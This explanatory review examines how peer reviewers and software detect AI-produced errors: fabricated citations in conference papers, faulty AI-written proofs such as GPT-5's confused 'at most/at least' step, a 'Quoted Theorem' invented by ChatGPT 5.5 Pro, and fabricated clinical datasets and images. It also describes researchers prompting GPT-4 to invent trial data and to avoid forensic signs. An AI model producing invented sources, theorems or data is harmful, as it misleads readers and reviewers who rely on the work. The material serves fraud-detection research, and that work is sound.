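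None of these methods shows that an AI system wrote a particular reference, but the timing suggests that AI caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. The share was higher in fields where more of the writing shows signs of AI use. But invalid references existed before chatbots, and people can repeat fabricated ones without using AI. For example, Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper, supposedly presented in 2024 at ACL, another of the conferences. Anyone who copied that entry would have included a fabricated citation.

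Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS citations to an earlier preprint and suggested that a model had learned it from there. But both papers present a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint may well be an early version of the NeurIPS paper, in which case the authors carried over their own mistake.

### Why these counts do not measure reviewers

GPTZero scanned only accepted papers, so its list does not show what share of fabricated citations reviewers caught. Bianchi and colleagues' count of mistakes in published papers has the same limitation.

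The list doesn't show how often reviewers notice fabricated citations, because we don't know how many submissions contained them. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that it rejected every paper in which a reviewer noticed a fabricated citation and accepted a quarter of those in which nobody did. About 50 accepted papers would then mean about 200 submissions with unnoticed fabrications. Reviewers would have caught none if 200 submissions contained fabrications, half if 400 did, and 80 per cent if 1,000 did.

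According to a statement by ACL, reviewers for its 2026 conference identified many non-existent references, and the organisers rejected those submissions. Software then checked the final versions of the accepted papers, and senior organisers confirmed by hand the references it flagged. They found more than 100 further papers with non-existent references that reviewers had missed. The statement does not give the number that reviewers caught.

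Even that number would not be enough to work out how often reviewers notice fabricated citations, because the final check covers only accepted papers. Suppose reviewers caught 100 submissions and the final check found another 100, which would suggest that reviewers caught 50 per cent. If the conference accepted one in four of the papers that nobody had flagged, those 100 came from 400 with unnoticed fabrications, and the other 300 were rejected for unrelated reasons. Reviewers would then have caught 100 out of 500, or 20 per cent.

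To measure reviewers' sensitivity to fabricated references properly, organisers would have to check every submission on arrival, withhold the results from reviewers, and then count the reports that mention a fabricated reference. They would also have to count the real references that reviewers wrongly challenged, and exclude references that authors added after review. The final check at ACL could not identify these later additions from the final versions alone.

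Sakai and colleagues used software to check references in the publicly available submissions to the review rounds that fed two of the 2025 conferences. The software could not match at least one reference in 30.3 and 24.3 per cent of those submissions, compared with 17.7 and 18.8 per cent of the papers accepted at the conferences. Some flagged papers evidently dropped out before acceptance. But these flags were not verified, most flags that were checked turned out to be wrong, and only about one submission in six was public. Reviewers may also have rejected the papers for other weaknesses.

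Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence by following the same papers through journal review. They traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references remained. Reviewers, editors and authors together had removed at most about 15 per cent. That is worse than the 29 per cent of planted errors that a single reviewer found in the *BMJ* trial, though the comparison is loose. The preprint figure excludes papers that journals rejected, and some of the unmatched references may be real works that nobody had a reason to remove.

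They also estimate that 78.8 per cent of non-existent references in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. Moderation is a lighter check than peer review, since moderators decide whether a manuscript belongs on the site and do not audit its references.

### Not recognised or not looked for

A reviewer who only reads the reference list is unlikely to recognise most of these citations as fabricated. The title attributed to Paolone sounds like a real article, and a reviewer from another specialty would not expect to know it. Sakai and colleagues make the same point about papers with one or two fabricated citations among dozens of sound ones, which were most of the cases they found. Ansari adds that a reviewer who clicks a link and sees a real paper may not notice that it is the wrong one.

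But at least eight of the 100 NeurIPS citations contain something that anybody would find odd, such as the authors "Firstname Lastname", "John Doe and Jane Smith" and "AnotherAuthor Zhang", or arXiv numbers that end in XXXX. The reference to Kingma and Ba takes slightly more knowledge to question, but almost all reviewers at a machine-learning conference would connect those names with Adam. The reviewers most likely did not read these entries, because anyone who read them with any attention would probably have questioned them.

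Reviewers' own accounts are consistent with this evidence. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 76.7 per cent of those who review papers said they do not check references thoroughly. The sample is small and may not represent reviewers in general, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

Reviewers probably miss fabricated citations because they lack the time to check them. The median paper in the study by Sakai and colleagues has 39 references, so a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 40 minutes, and references rarely determine whether a paper is accepted. The NeurIPS board told *Fortune* that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, but the papers on GPTZero's list still passed review that year.

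Selection seems to explain less, because authors who removed every reference that looked wrong would have removed "Firstname Lastname". Xu and colleagues found that 41.5 per cent of the authors they surveyed copy formatted references into their papers without checking them.

None of these studies tested reviewers directly by pointing them to particular references and asking whether each work exists. Most reviewers would probably do well on such a test if they could search, though not perfectly. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. A reviewer who finds one of these entries and checks no further may conclude that the work exists.

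### Whether a false reference discredits the paper

The NeurIPS board responded to GPTZero's report by saying that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. It suggested that an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked for a formatted reference. At least one case fits this account. AutoSciDACT, a paper on automated discovery, cited a real paper with the correct first author, but the model had changed the title, the year and the other authors. The researchers told GPTZero that something had gone wrong in generating the reference and supplied the correct one.

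Ansari objects that this treats a fabricated citation like a typing error. A reader can still find a work whose author's name is misspelt, but nobody can check a claim that rests on a work that does not exist. Jessica (2026), writing on a Columbia University statistics blog, mocks the board's position in her title, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, and asks what one fabricated reference reveals about the rest of a paper.

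The harm a fabricated citation does depends partly on what it supports. If it is one of six examples of earlier work in an introduction, the experiments are unaffected, but if a proof relies on a lemma from the cited work, the proof has a gap. None of the audits sorted its cases this way, so nobody knows how many are harmless.

A fabricated reference may also be a sign of carelessness elsewhere in a paper. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found fabricated references at about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were not checking references, so they presumably rejected the manuscripts for other reasons. A fabricated reference is therefore a reason to look more closely at the rest of the paper, but it does not show that the main result is wrong. The board's statement is correct on that point, but it gives no reason to assume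 that the rest of the paper received more care than the references.

Corrections after publication are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### Rules at conferences and arXiv

Organisers have mostly held authors responsible. ACL requires authors to verify that every cited work exists, and treats a non-existent reference as a breach of its ethics policy whether a person or a model produced it. In 2026 it rejected more than 100 accepted papers after its final check flagged them. It later required their authors to go through the normal resubmission process.

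Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors are responsible for the whole paper, including its references, and hallucinated citations violate the code of conduct. NeurIPS and ICLR both consider such citations grounds for rejecting or retracting a paper, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Researchers who use hallucinated references also face a ban from arXiv, according to a 2026 *Nature* report cited in Badalova and Mayr's (2026) *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

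Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties, since an author can copy a fabricated entry from a database in good faith. They would rather give authors a tool to check their references before submission and let them correct any errors it finds. ACL responds that authors should have consulted the source in any case, and an author who tried to open the cited paper would have found that it did not exist.

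### Automated reference checking

Software can look up every reference in a paper, which reviewers rarely have time to do, but it wrongly flags many sound references. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked all the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 faulty, counting a reference as faulty if the work did not exist or the citation gave wrong details. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

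| Tool | Faulty references flagged | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference, a far better result than any group of human reviewers achieved in the planted-error trials. But almost a third of the references in this test were faulty, while Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv are fabricated. Among 10,000 arXiv references, 39 would be fabricated. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would flag about 38 of them and about 5,000 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

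Three documents are too few to establish a tool's error rate, and the tools often failed for mundane reasons, such as misreading a PDF or not finding a work in an incomplete database. Checkers can do better in fields with good catalogues. The software that Sakai and colleagues used flagged only 0.55 per cent of the references it checked, but only one in ten of the papers it flagged contained a confirmed fabrication. Papers with more flags were more likely to contain one. The share was about 5 per cent for papers with a single flag, about 61 per cent for those with four, and 100 per cent for those with nine or more.

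Other audits also had to discard most of what their software flagged. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 of 2,530 flagged references, which took 16 people about a month. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed 30 of 464. A conference can do this work if organisers or authors check the flagged references, as ACL's organisers did, but flags alone are not a safe basis for rejecting a paper.

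These tools check whether a cited work exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider real papers cited for claims they do not support to be more common than invented papers, and harder to detect. A reviewer has to read the cited paper to find such an error.

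## Confident derivations that fail: AI proofs read by mathematicians

A reviewer who doubts a step in a proof has to work out whether it follows, and can't just search for a title as they could with a citation. Human mathematicians publish faulty steps too, as in the 2021 ICLR paper with the flawed theorem about graphs. AI systems can now write a long proof in an expert's style in minutes, whether or not the argument holds.

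### The Gödel Test

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five unproved conjectures from their own field, submodular maximisation. A submodular function assigns a value to every set of items, where items may overlap in usefulness but never make each other more valuable. A computer and a tablet fit this description, but a left and a right shoe do not. Researchers in the field look for algorithms that choose a permitted set of items, and for proofs that the chosen set is always worth at least some fraction of the best one. Feldman and Karbasi aimed for problems that a strong student could solve within a day. They supplied one or two research papers with each problem, but no hints.

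| Problem | What they asked for | What GPT-5 produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A guarantee for the sum of two functions, only one of which always grows as items are added | A correct adaptation of a published proof, with small inaccuracies |
| 2 | How far an algorithm must overstep a constraint to get close to the best value | A valid answer that refuted the conjecture |
| 3 | A guarantee for functions that are only roughly submodular | A proof that was correct in general but skipped many steps, then a fuller one on request |
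| 4 | A guarantee that combines ideas from two papers | Known results, then a wrong proof on request |
| 5 | An extension of a published result from one constraint to two | The algorithm they had in mind, with a wrong proof |

In Problem 2, an algorithm may take more items than the constraint permits, and the question is by what factor. For a constraint with parameter *p* = 3, the conjectured factor for coming within one eighth of the best value was 2, while GPT-5's was 8. Feldman and Karbasi checked the argument and accepted GPT-5's answer. A reviewer who judged the proof by whether it reached the expected result would have wrongly reported an error.

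That proof did contain a false step. For *p* = 1 and the same target, its chain of inequalities becomes 1/8 ≤ 0.223 ≤ 1/8, and the second inequality is false. The mistake is harmless because the proof works without the middle number. The errors in the proofs for Problems 4 and 5 were fatal, yet both proofs at first looked plausible and even convincing to Feldman and Karbasi, who had co-written some of the papers they supplied.

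### A faulty step that is easy to pass over

The fifth problem started from a paper by Chen, Feldman and Karbasi that handles a single constraint, such as a rule that no two members of a committee may come from the same department. An algorithm builds the committee one member at a time, and the proof compares it with the best possible committee. Whenever the algorithm adds someone, the proof crosses off the member of the best committee who comes from the same department.

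Suppose *m* members of the best committee remain. The algorithm picks at random from *m* candidates, and each remaining member clashes with exactly one of them, so her chance of being crossed off is 1/*m*. The best committee therefore shrinks by one person per round, slowly enough for the rest of the proof to work.

With a second rule, that no two members may come from the same country, a new member can clash with one person over her department and another over her country. Each remaining member may then clash with two of the *m* candidates, so her chance of being crossed off can be as high as 2/*m*. GPT-5's proof goes from the correct premise that each member clashes with *at least* one candidate to the conclusion that her chance of being crossed off is *at most* 1/*m*, but the premise only supports a chance of *at least* 1/*m*.

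GPT-5's proof treats each round as removing one member of the best committee, but a round can remove two. If the best committee has ten members, the proof implies that five remain after five rounds, when there may be none left. Feldman and Karbasi trace the most significant errors in the proof to this confusion.

A reader could easily miss the step. The bound of 1/*m* is correct in the paper that the proof adapts, and GPT-5 omitted most of the argument as identical to a published lemma. The proof also halves the algorithm's expected gain in each round, which makes it look as if the second constraint has already been dealt with. Feldman and Karbasi point out that this halving was unnecessary. The final result looks reasonable too, because a harder problem ought to have a weaker guarantee. For a fully submodular function, the guarantee falls from one quarter of the best value under one constraint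 to one ninth under two.

Checking the result against known cases would not have exposed the wrong proof in Problem 4 either. The proof's final formula agrees with published results in three special cases, as GPT-5 pointed out. But for the cases in between, the proof uses a tool that works only for submodular functions, and the problem concerned a broader class.

Feldman and Karbasi found the flaws only when they examined the proofs in detail. Since they could recognise the errors, their first impression was favourable because they had not yet checked the relevant steps closely enough. GPT-5 spent less than twelve minutes on each answer, but checking the answers took so long that they limited the study to five conjectures and one model. They did not measure how many errors a typical expert would have missed.

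### First Proof

GPT-5's results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer systems solve much harder problems. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. They noted that experts would have to grade the attempts by hand, because a correct proof could differ from the one the question's author knew. According to Scientific American, experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the answers were released.

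On 14 February, OpenAI posted an internal model's attempts at all ten First Proof problems. Its own staff thought that the proof for the second, a question in representation theory, was probably correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians had convinced them by 20 February that it was wrong. Selection may have contributed to the mistake, because for some problems the staff had chosen the best of several attempts by their own judgement.

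A company may also withdraw a mathematical claim for reasons other than a failed proof. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom objected immediately, because GPT-5 had found existing solutions that his website did not list.

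The organisers ran a stricter test in June, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They gave most weight to correctness, and the editors combined their reports into one verdict.

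| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because of a technical fault, and timeouts disrupted some of Momus's runs. In all, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. In preliminary tests that spring, several leading models had solved none of the ten.

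Some of the rejected solutions were easy to judge because they stated that they were incomplete, as at least four did. But ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to a problem in metric geometry relied on a "Quoted Theorem" attributed to a real paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed quotation was essentially the statement that the system had to prove. All three referees noticed the error.

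The same system made a less obvious error in a problem about whether a randomly disturbed heat equation can have more than one *invariant measure*, a pattern of random behaviour that stays the same over time. The proof cited a theorem as if it held for every starting state, when it holds only for *almost every* one. The excluded states have probability zero under the first invariant measure, but a second measure could be concentrated entirely on them, so the proof did not rule out a second measure. A reader needs to know exactly what the cited theorem says to recognise this error, and Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would find it hard to isolate.

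Referees repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. A solution might call a crucial claim "standard", or cite papers that did not contain it. Care in the easy parts was therefore weak evidence that the hard parts were correct, and a reviewer with limited time would have done better to start with the important claims that had the shortest justifications.

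Correct proofs could also be hard to check. One referee rated a solution essentially flawless but struggled to verify it line by line, because its technical arguments were tangled together and unexplained. Another referee, reading a correct solution, questioned a step that turned out to follow from a textbook formula.

### What the referees may have missed

The referees worked under better conditions than most peer reviewers. The solutions were at most 12 pages long, most of the refereeing took place at a two-day meeting, and the organisers had chosen people who knew the subject. Even so, we cannot calculate what share of the errors the referees caught, because nobody knows how many errors the solutions contained.

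*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses 16 of these proofs to test automatic checkers, treating the 24 errors that the referees found as the complete list. This makes it possible to count the errors that a checker misses, but the list omits any error that every referee overlooked. If a checker found such an error, the finding might count as a false alarm.

The published reports could be used to estimate roughly how many errors the referees missed. Suppose one referee finds six errors in a proof and another finds five, with three in common. The second referee has found half of the first one's errors. If she finds half of all errors, the proof contains about ten, and the two referees together have missed two. The true number would probably be higher, because some errors are hard for every referee to find. The First Proof referees could also ask each other mathematical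 questions, which may have made their findings overlap more, and that would lower the estimate.

Neither the Gödel Test nor First Proof compares how often mathematicians miss errors in AI-written and human-written proofs. In First Proof's second batch, a single referee read each human solution before the test, and some authors revised their work in response. Abouzaid and colleagues give no count of the errors found in this review.

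### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the reader

Mathematicians can avoid much of this reading by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. An author can still leave a gap by writing the word "sorry" in place of an argument, but such gaps are easy to find. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reports that the accompanying Lean files contained no "sorry".

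Lean would have blocked the errors described above. It would not have accepted "at most" where the argument gave "at least", or "every" where a theorem gave "almost every". An author who relied on an invented theorem would have had to prove it or declare it as an assumption.

The reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. In the metric geometry problem, UCLA's system proved a weaker theorem than the one Guth had posed. Lean would have accepted a correct proof of that weaker theorem, since it checks a proof only against the formal statement, not against the problem Guth posed. For the same reason, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* adds a step that compares the proved statement with the assigned problem before checking the proof.

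A formal statement can also differ from the paper's in ways that are hard to see. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a formula that matches the paper symbol for symbol may mean something else. An extra assumption can make a theorem true but much narrower. For example, GPT-5's algorithm for two constraints needs a set of a certain size in every round, which may not exist. A formal theorem that assumed it exists would not cover the cases where the algorithm fails.

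Reviewers of a formalised proof can therefore concentrate on the main statement, its assumptions and the definitions it uses. These are usually much shorter than the proof, though the definitions may be complicated. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reports that experts still had to check the translation into code for the ten August results. Lean also cannot check whether an author has given proper credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports accusations of improper credit in the same ten results.

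### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced most of the work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that those without one might contain errors.

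OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

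OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. With the three withdrawals, that makes 17 of the 722, or 2.4 per cent. This is not an error rate, because hardly anybody could have read the collection closely in a day. It also counts one sign error three times and includes some revisions that only clarified assumptions or updated a citation.

Outside mathematicians have so far examined only parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases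 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some unformalised proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Reviewers may take longer to find those errors when a proof is poorly written. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague tried to read a manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He could not follow it and said he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Rejecting an unreadable proof protects the journal but does not establish whether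 the proof is correct.

Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have let mathematicians start with results whose logic a computer had already checked.

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, and this selection also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model solved 300 problems correctly and wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 1,000 others. If OpenAI's checks caught 95 per cent of the wrong proofs and passed all the correct ones, 50 of the remaining 350 proofs would be wrong, or one in seven. Those 50 would already have passed a careful check, so later readers might miss many of them too. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how strong this selection was.

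## Invented data that look plausible: data sets, tables and images

A patient reader can find the flaw in a proof because the whole argument is on the page, but a paper about an experiment contains only a summary of the evidence, usually some averages, a few tables and a selection of images. Even if the data were invented, the paper may contain no contradiction for a reviewer to find.

### A clinical trial that never took place

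In November 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to invent a clinical trial. The model could write and run programs using a tool called Advanced Data Analysis. According to AiScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), the researchers asked for data on two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. One operation replaces all the damaged layers, while the other leaves the innermost layer in place. They told the model to make the second operation look better on an imaging test and in how well patients could see.

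Within minutes they had records for 160 men and 140 women that supported this conclusion. A real trial with 77 participants, reported in 2010, had found that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years.

*Nature*'s news team asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to screen the data. The blog Science Surf published a second analysis, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, using a copy of the data from the Italian researchers. The table combines the main signs from both analyses.

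| Sign in the raw data | Why it is suspicious | What a paper would normally report |
|---|---|---|
| Many names do not match the recorded sex | Hospital records rarely get this wrong so often | The number of men and women |
| Too many ages end in 7 or 8 | Final digits should be roughly evenly spread | The average age |
| Measurements before and after surgery are unrelated | A patient's starting point usually affects the result | Group averages before and after |
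| No value is missing | Patients miss appointments and staff forget entries | Often nothing |
| Some operations took place at weekends | Surgeons usually schedule these operations on weekdays | The period of the study |
| Eyesight takes only five different values | Real measurements vary more | The average |

The test of final digits is simple. In a data set of 300 ages, about a fifth, or 60, should end in 7 or 8. Chance alone would produce 81 or more in only about one in 500 such data sets. But the analyst needs the individual ages, because their last digits cannot be recovered from an average such as 38.4 years.

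A reader can sometimes tell from published figures that the correlation is missing. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 10 both before and after surgery. If each patient's two values are unrelated, the changes have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. If the values have a correlation of 0.7, it is √(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.7 × 10 × 10), or about 8. A reported 14 therefore shows that the correlation is absent, but only to a reader who does the calculation and knows what to expect. Even specialists may disagree about what to expect. The Science Surf analyst did not expect a strong correlation between eyesight before and after the operation, while Wilkinson and Lu counted its absence as a warning sign.

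The two analyses also give different impressions of how hard the fraud was to find. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports that Wilkinson and Lu found inconsistencies only after a thorough examination, while the blogger needed only a "quick & dirty" script. All three had the raw data and a reason to suspect it, and most reviewers have neither. Bernd Pulverer, chief editor of *EMBO Reports*, told *Nature* that peer review often stops short of a full re-analysis. Reviewers who missed this fraud would mostly have done so because they did not examine the data closely enough. In manuscript-only review, where the checker sees the paper but not its underlying data, they could not have examined the data at all.

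### Data made to pass the tests

Taloni told Medical Technology, a trade magazine, that someone who finds a flaw in an invented data set can repair it with further prompts. He and a larger team tested this in November 2024 and reported the results in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). They first had GPT-4o produce 12 data sets for three fictional eye studies. They ran 304 statistical tests on these and found 103 signs of fabrication, including mismatched names and sexes, weekend visits, wrongly calculated ages, very weak correlations and repetitive final digits.

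They then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding such marks, and had a customised version of the model produce 12 more data sets. This time only 14 of the 304 tests found a problem, and four of the 12 data sets passed as authentic. If every test had used the usual 5 per cent threshold, genuine data would have failed about 15 of them by chance. The number of failed tests therefore no longer helped much in detecting fabrication, though suspicious distributions and other problems still exposed some of the data sets.

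The researchers wrote the instructions and chose the tests, so the forgeries may have been unusually well suited to passing them. A screener with different tests might have caught more. All 24 data sets were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same tests would wrongly flag a real one. But it is a clear case of selection, because removing the signs that analysts look for leaves data with signs that they don't look for. OpenAI has since replaced the model used in the experiment several times, and newer models can probably follow such instructions more exactly.

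### A fake article read by specialists

Without raw data, a reviewer has to judge whether the study itself is believable. Májovský, Černý and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Generate Fraudulent but Authentic-Looking Scientific Medical Articles*, had ChatGPT write up a neurosurgical trial that never happened. The article claimed that deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, helped patients whose depression had resisted other treatment. It took about an hour to produce and had 1,992 words and 17 references. A neurosurgeon wrote the prompts but gave only general instructions, such as to make a section longer.

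A professor of neurosurgery, a psychiatrist and a statistician then reviewed the article. All three were co-authors who knew it was fake, so their comments show what an expert can find but not how often an unsuspecting reviewer would find it.

The neurosurgeon thought the article technically proficient but too short. It lacked an ethics approval number and did not say whether the trial was registered. Eight of its references were faulty, including four to works that do not exist. The statistician approved of the chosen tests but noticed that the averages in one table differed from those in the text. The psychiatrist objected that the article never defined treatment-resistant depression and neglected side effects.

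The psychiatrist also wrote that the study could be considered groundbreaking. The largest similar studies had included only 25 patients and had no placebo group, and far more patients responded to treatment in this study than in earlier research. A reviewer who trusts the authors would probably count these facts in the paper's favour, although a suspicious reader would ask how such a trial could have taken place without others in the field hearing of it.

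The neurosurgeon called the missing registration a minor issue, but it may have been the most useful clue. Researchers normally list randomised trials in a public registry, and a reviewer can look up an entry almost as easily as a cited paper. A forger could copy a real trial's registration number, so the reviewer would also have to check that the entry describes the same study.

Májovský and colleagues conclude that the errors were indistinguishable from those a human could make. This is fair for the vague definitions and missing details, but less so for the reference list, where almost a quarter of the references do not exist. *Open Science and Software Assistance* (Ballester, 2023), a published response, argues that the underlying problem is older than ChatGPT, because fraudulent work of any origin can thrive when readers cannot see the data or reproduce the results.

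### Scientific images

Reviewers see the images that authors select, so studies of AI-generated images can test whether experts recognise a fake directly in front of them. Unlike with text, recognising that an AI system made an image is the same as finding the error, because an AI-generated photograph of a tissue sample is false if the authors present it as an observation.

The largest such study, *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024), showed 816 students at German universities eight genuine and eight artificial images of mouse kidney tissue. The 526 "experts" had studied such images in their training, and the other 290 students had never seen one. The experts recognised 69 per cent of the artificial images but also called 31 per cent of the genuine ones artificial. Ten experts judged every image correctly. The artificial images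 were harder to recognise when the image generator had trained on 15 real images instead of three.

The students were probably less skilled than a pathologist, but they knew that some images were artificial, and a reviewer usually has no such warning.

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested whether people who review papers for journals could tell AI-altered images from the originals. They started with 52 published images. Some were western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains, and the others showed tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. The researchers used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make an altered copy of each, with prompts such as a request to keep the background and reverse the trend. They usually needed five to ten attempts, and discarded the failures.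 The 24 reviewers they tested had doctorates and more than five years' experience.

| Judges | Artificial images recognised | Genuine images called artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Students without histology training (Hartung and colleagues) | 55% | 46% |
| Students with histology training (Hartung and colleagues) | 69% | 31% |
| Experienced reviewers of biomedical papers (Luo and colleagues) | 38.5% | 38.5% |

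The reviewers flagged 38.5 per cent of the fake images, a higher detection rate than the 29 per cent in the first *BMJ* trial. But they also flagged 38.5 per cent of the genuine images, so an image they called fake was no more likely to be fake than one they accepted.

Reviewers differed widely in the share of forgeries they caught (standard deviation 18.9 percentage points) but much less in overall accuracy (6.9 points). They probably differed mainly in how suspicious they were, in which case those who caught more forgeries would also have rejected more genuine images.

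Chemistry World describes a similar result for electron microscopy. Nadiia Davydiuk, a doctoral researcher in Dresden, used ChatGPT to create images of nonexistent materials, including one that resembled a puffed corn snack. Her group leader, Quinn Besford, could not tell them from real ones. The team then showed 250 scientists pairs of real and artificial images. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, a 2026 article on materials research, reports that the experts were right between 40 and 51 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Besford thinks journals should stop demanding perfect images. If scientists have learned to expect clean images, a tidy forgery may even look more normal to them than a real sample with some dirt on it.

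Doctors have done better with medical scans. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that radiologists in one study recognised 75 per cent of artificial images and wrongly rejected about 17 per cent of real ones. They recognised 91 per cent of the X-rays but only 70 per cent of the CT scans. In a separate study of X-rays, 17 radiologists from six countries averaged 75 per cent after being told that some images were artificial, according to Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Hartung and colleagues caution against comparing such figures directly, because the results depend on the image generator and the effort put into each forgery. Luo's team also kept only its successful forgeries, as a real fraudster would.

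All these judges looked at the images, so inattention explains much less than it did for fabricated citations. Most of them apparently did not recognise what was wrong. *When expertise fails*, a small study of skin photographs, suggests that lack of knowledge is not always the reason. In it, 31 dermatologists tried to find one AI-generated picture of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches of skin, among three real ones. Trainees found it more often than senior doctors, but once the researchers revealed the answer, the senior doctors could name specific biological inconsistencies in the artificial picture. They may have had the knowledge without thinking to use it, or they may have found faults because they now knew which picture to criticise. With only one artificial picture, the study cannot separate these possibilities.

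Luo and colleagues want journals to tell reviewers to look for biological inconsistencies instead of traces of editing. The dermatologists' explanations give some reason to think this advice might work, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps reviewers detect more fabrications without also causing more false alarms.

Detection software also makes mistakes. In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) tested three detectors on 48 artificial and 48 authentic blots. One missed only two of the artificial blots but flagged 22 of the authentic ones. Another flagged only six authentic blots but missed 39 artificial ones. Publishers that set up a screening program must also choose between missing more artificial images and flagging more authentic ones. When image-integrity consultant Mike Rossner ran the program Proofig on the Dresden team's article, it missed the artificial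 images, though the company's founder later got it to flag one figure. The founder told Chemistry World that the company keeps false alarms very low to protect authors and avoid overwhelming editors, and that some artificial images may go undetected as a result.

### Tables of results

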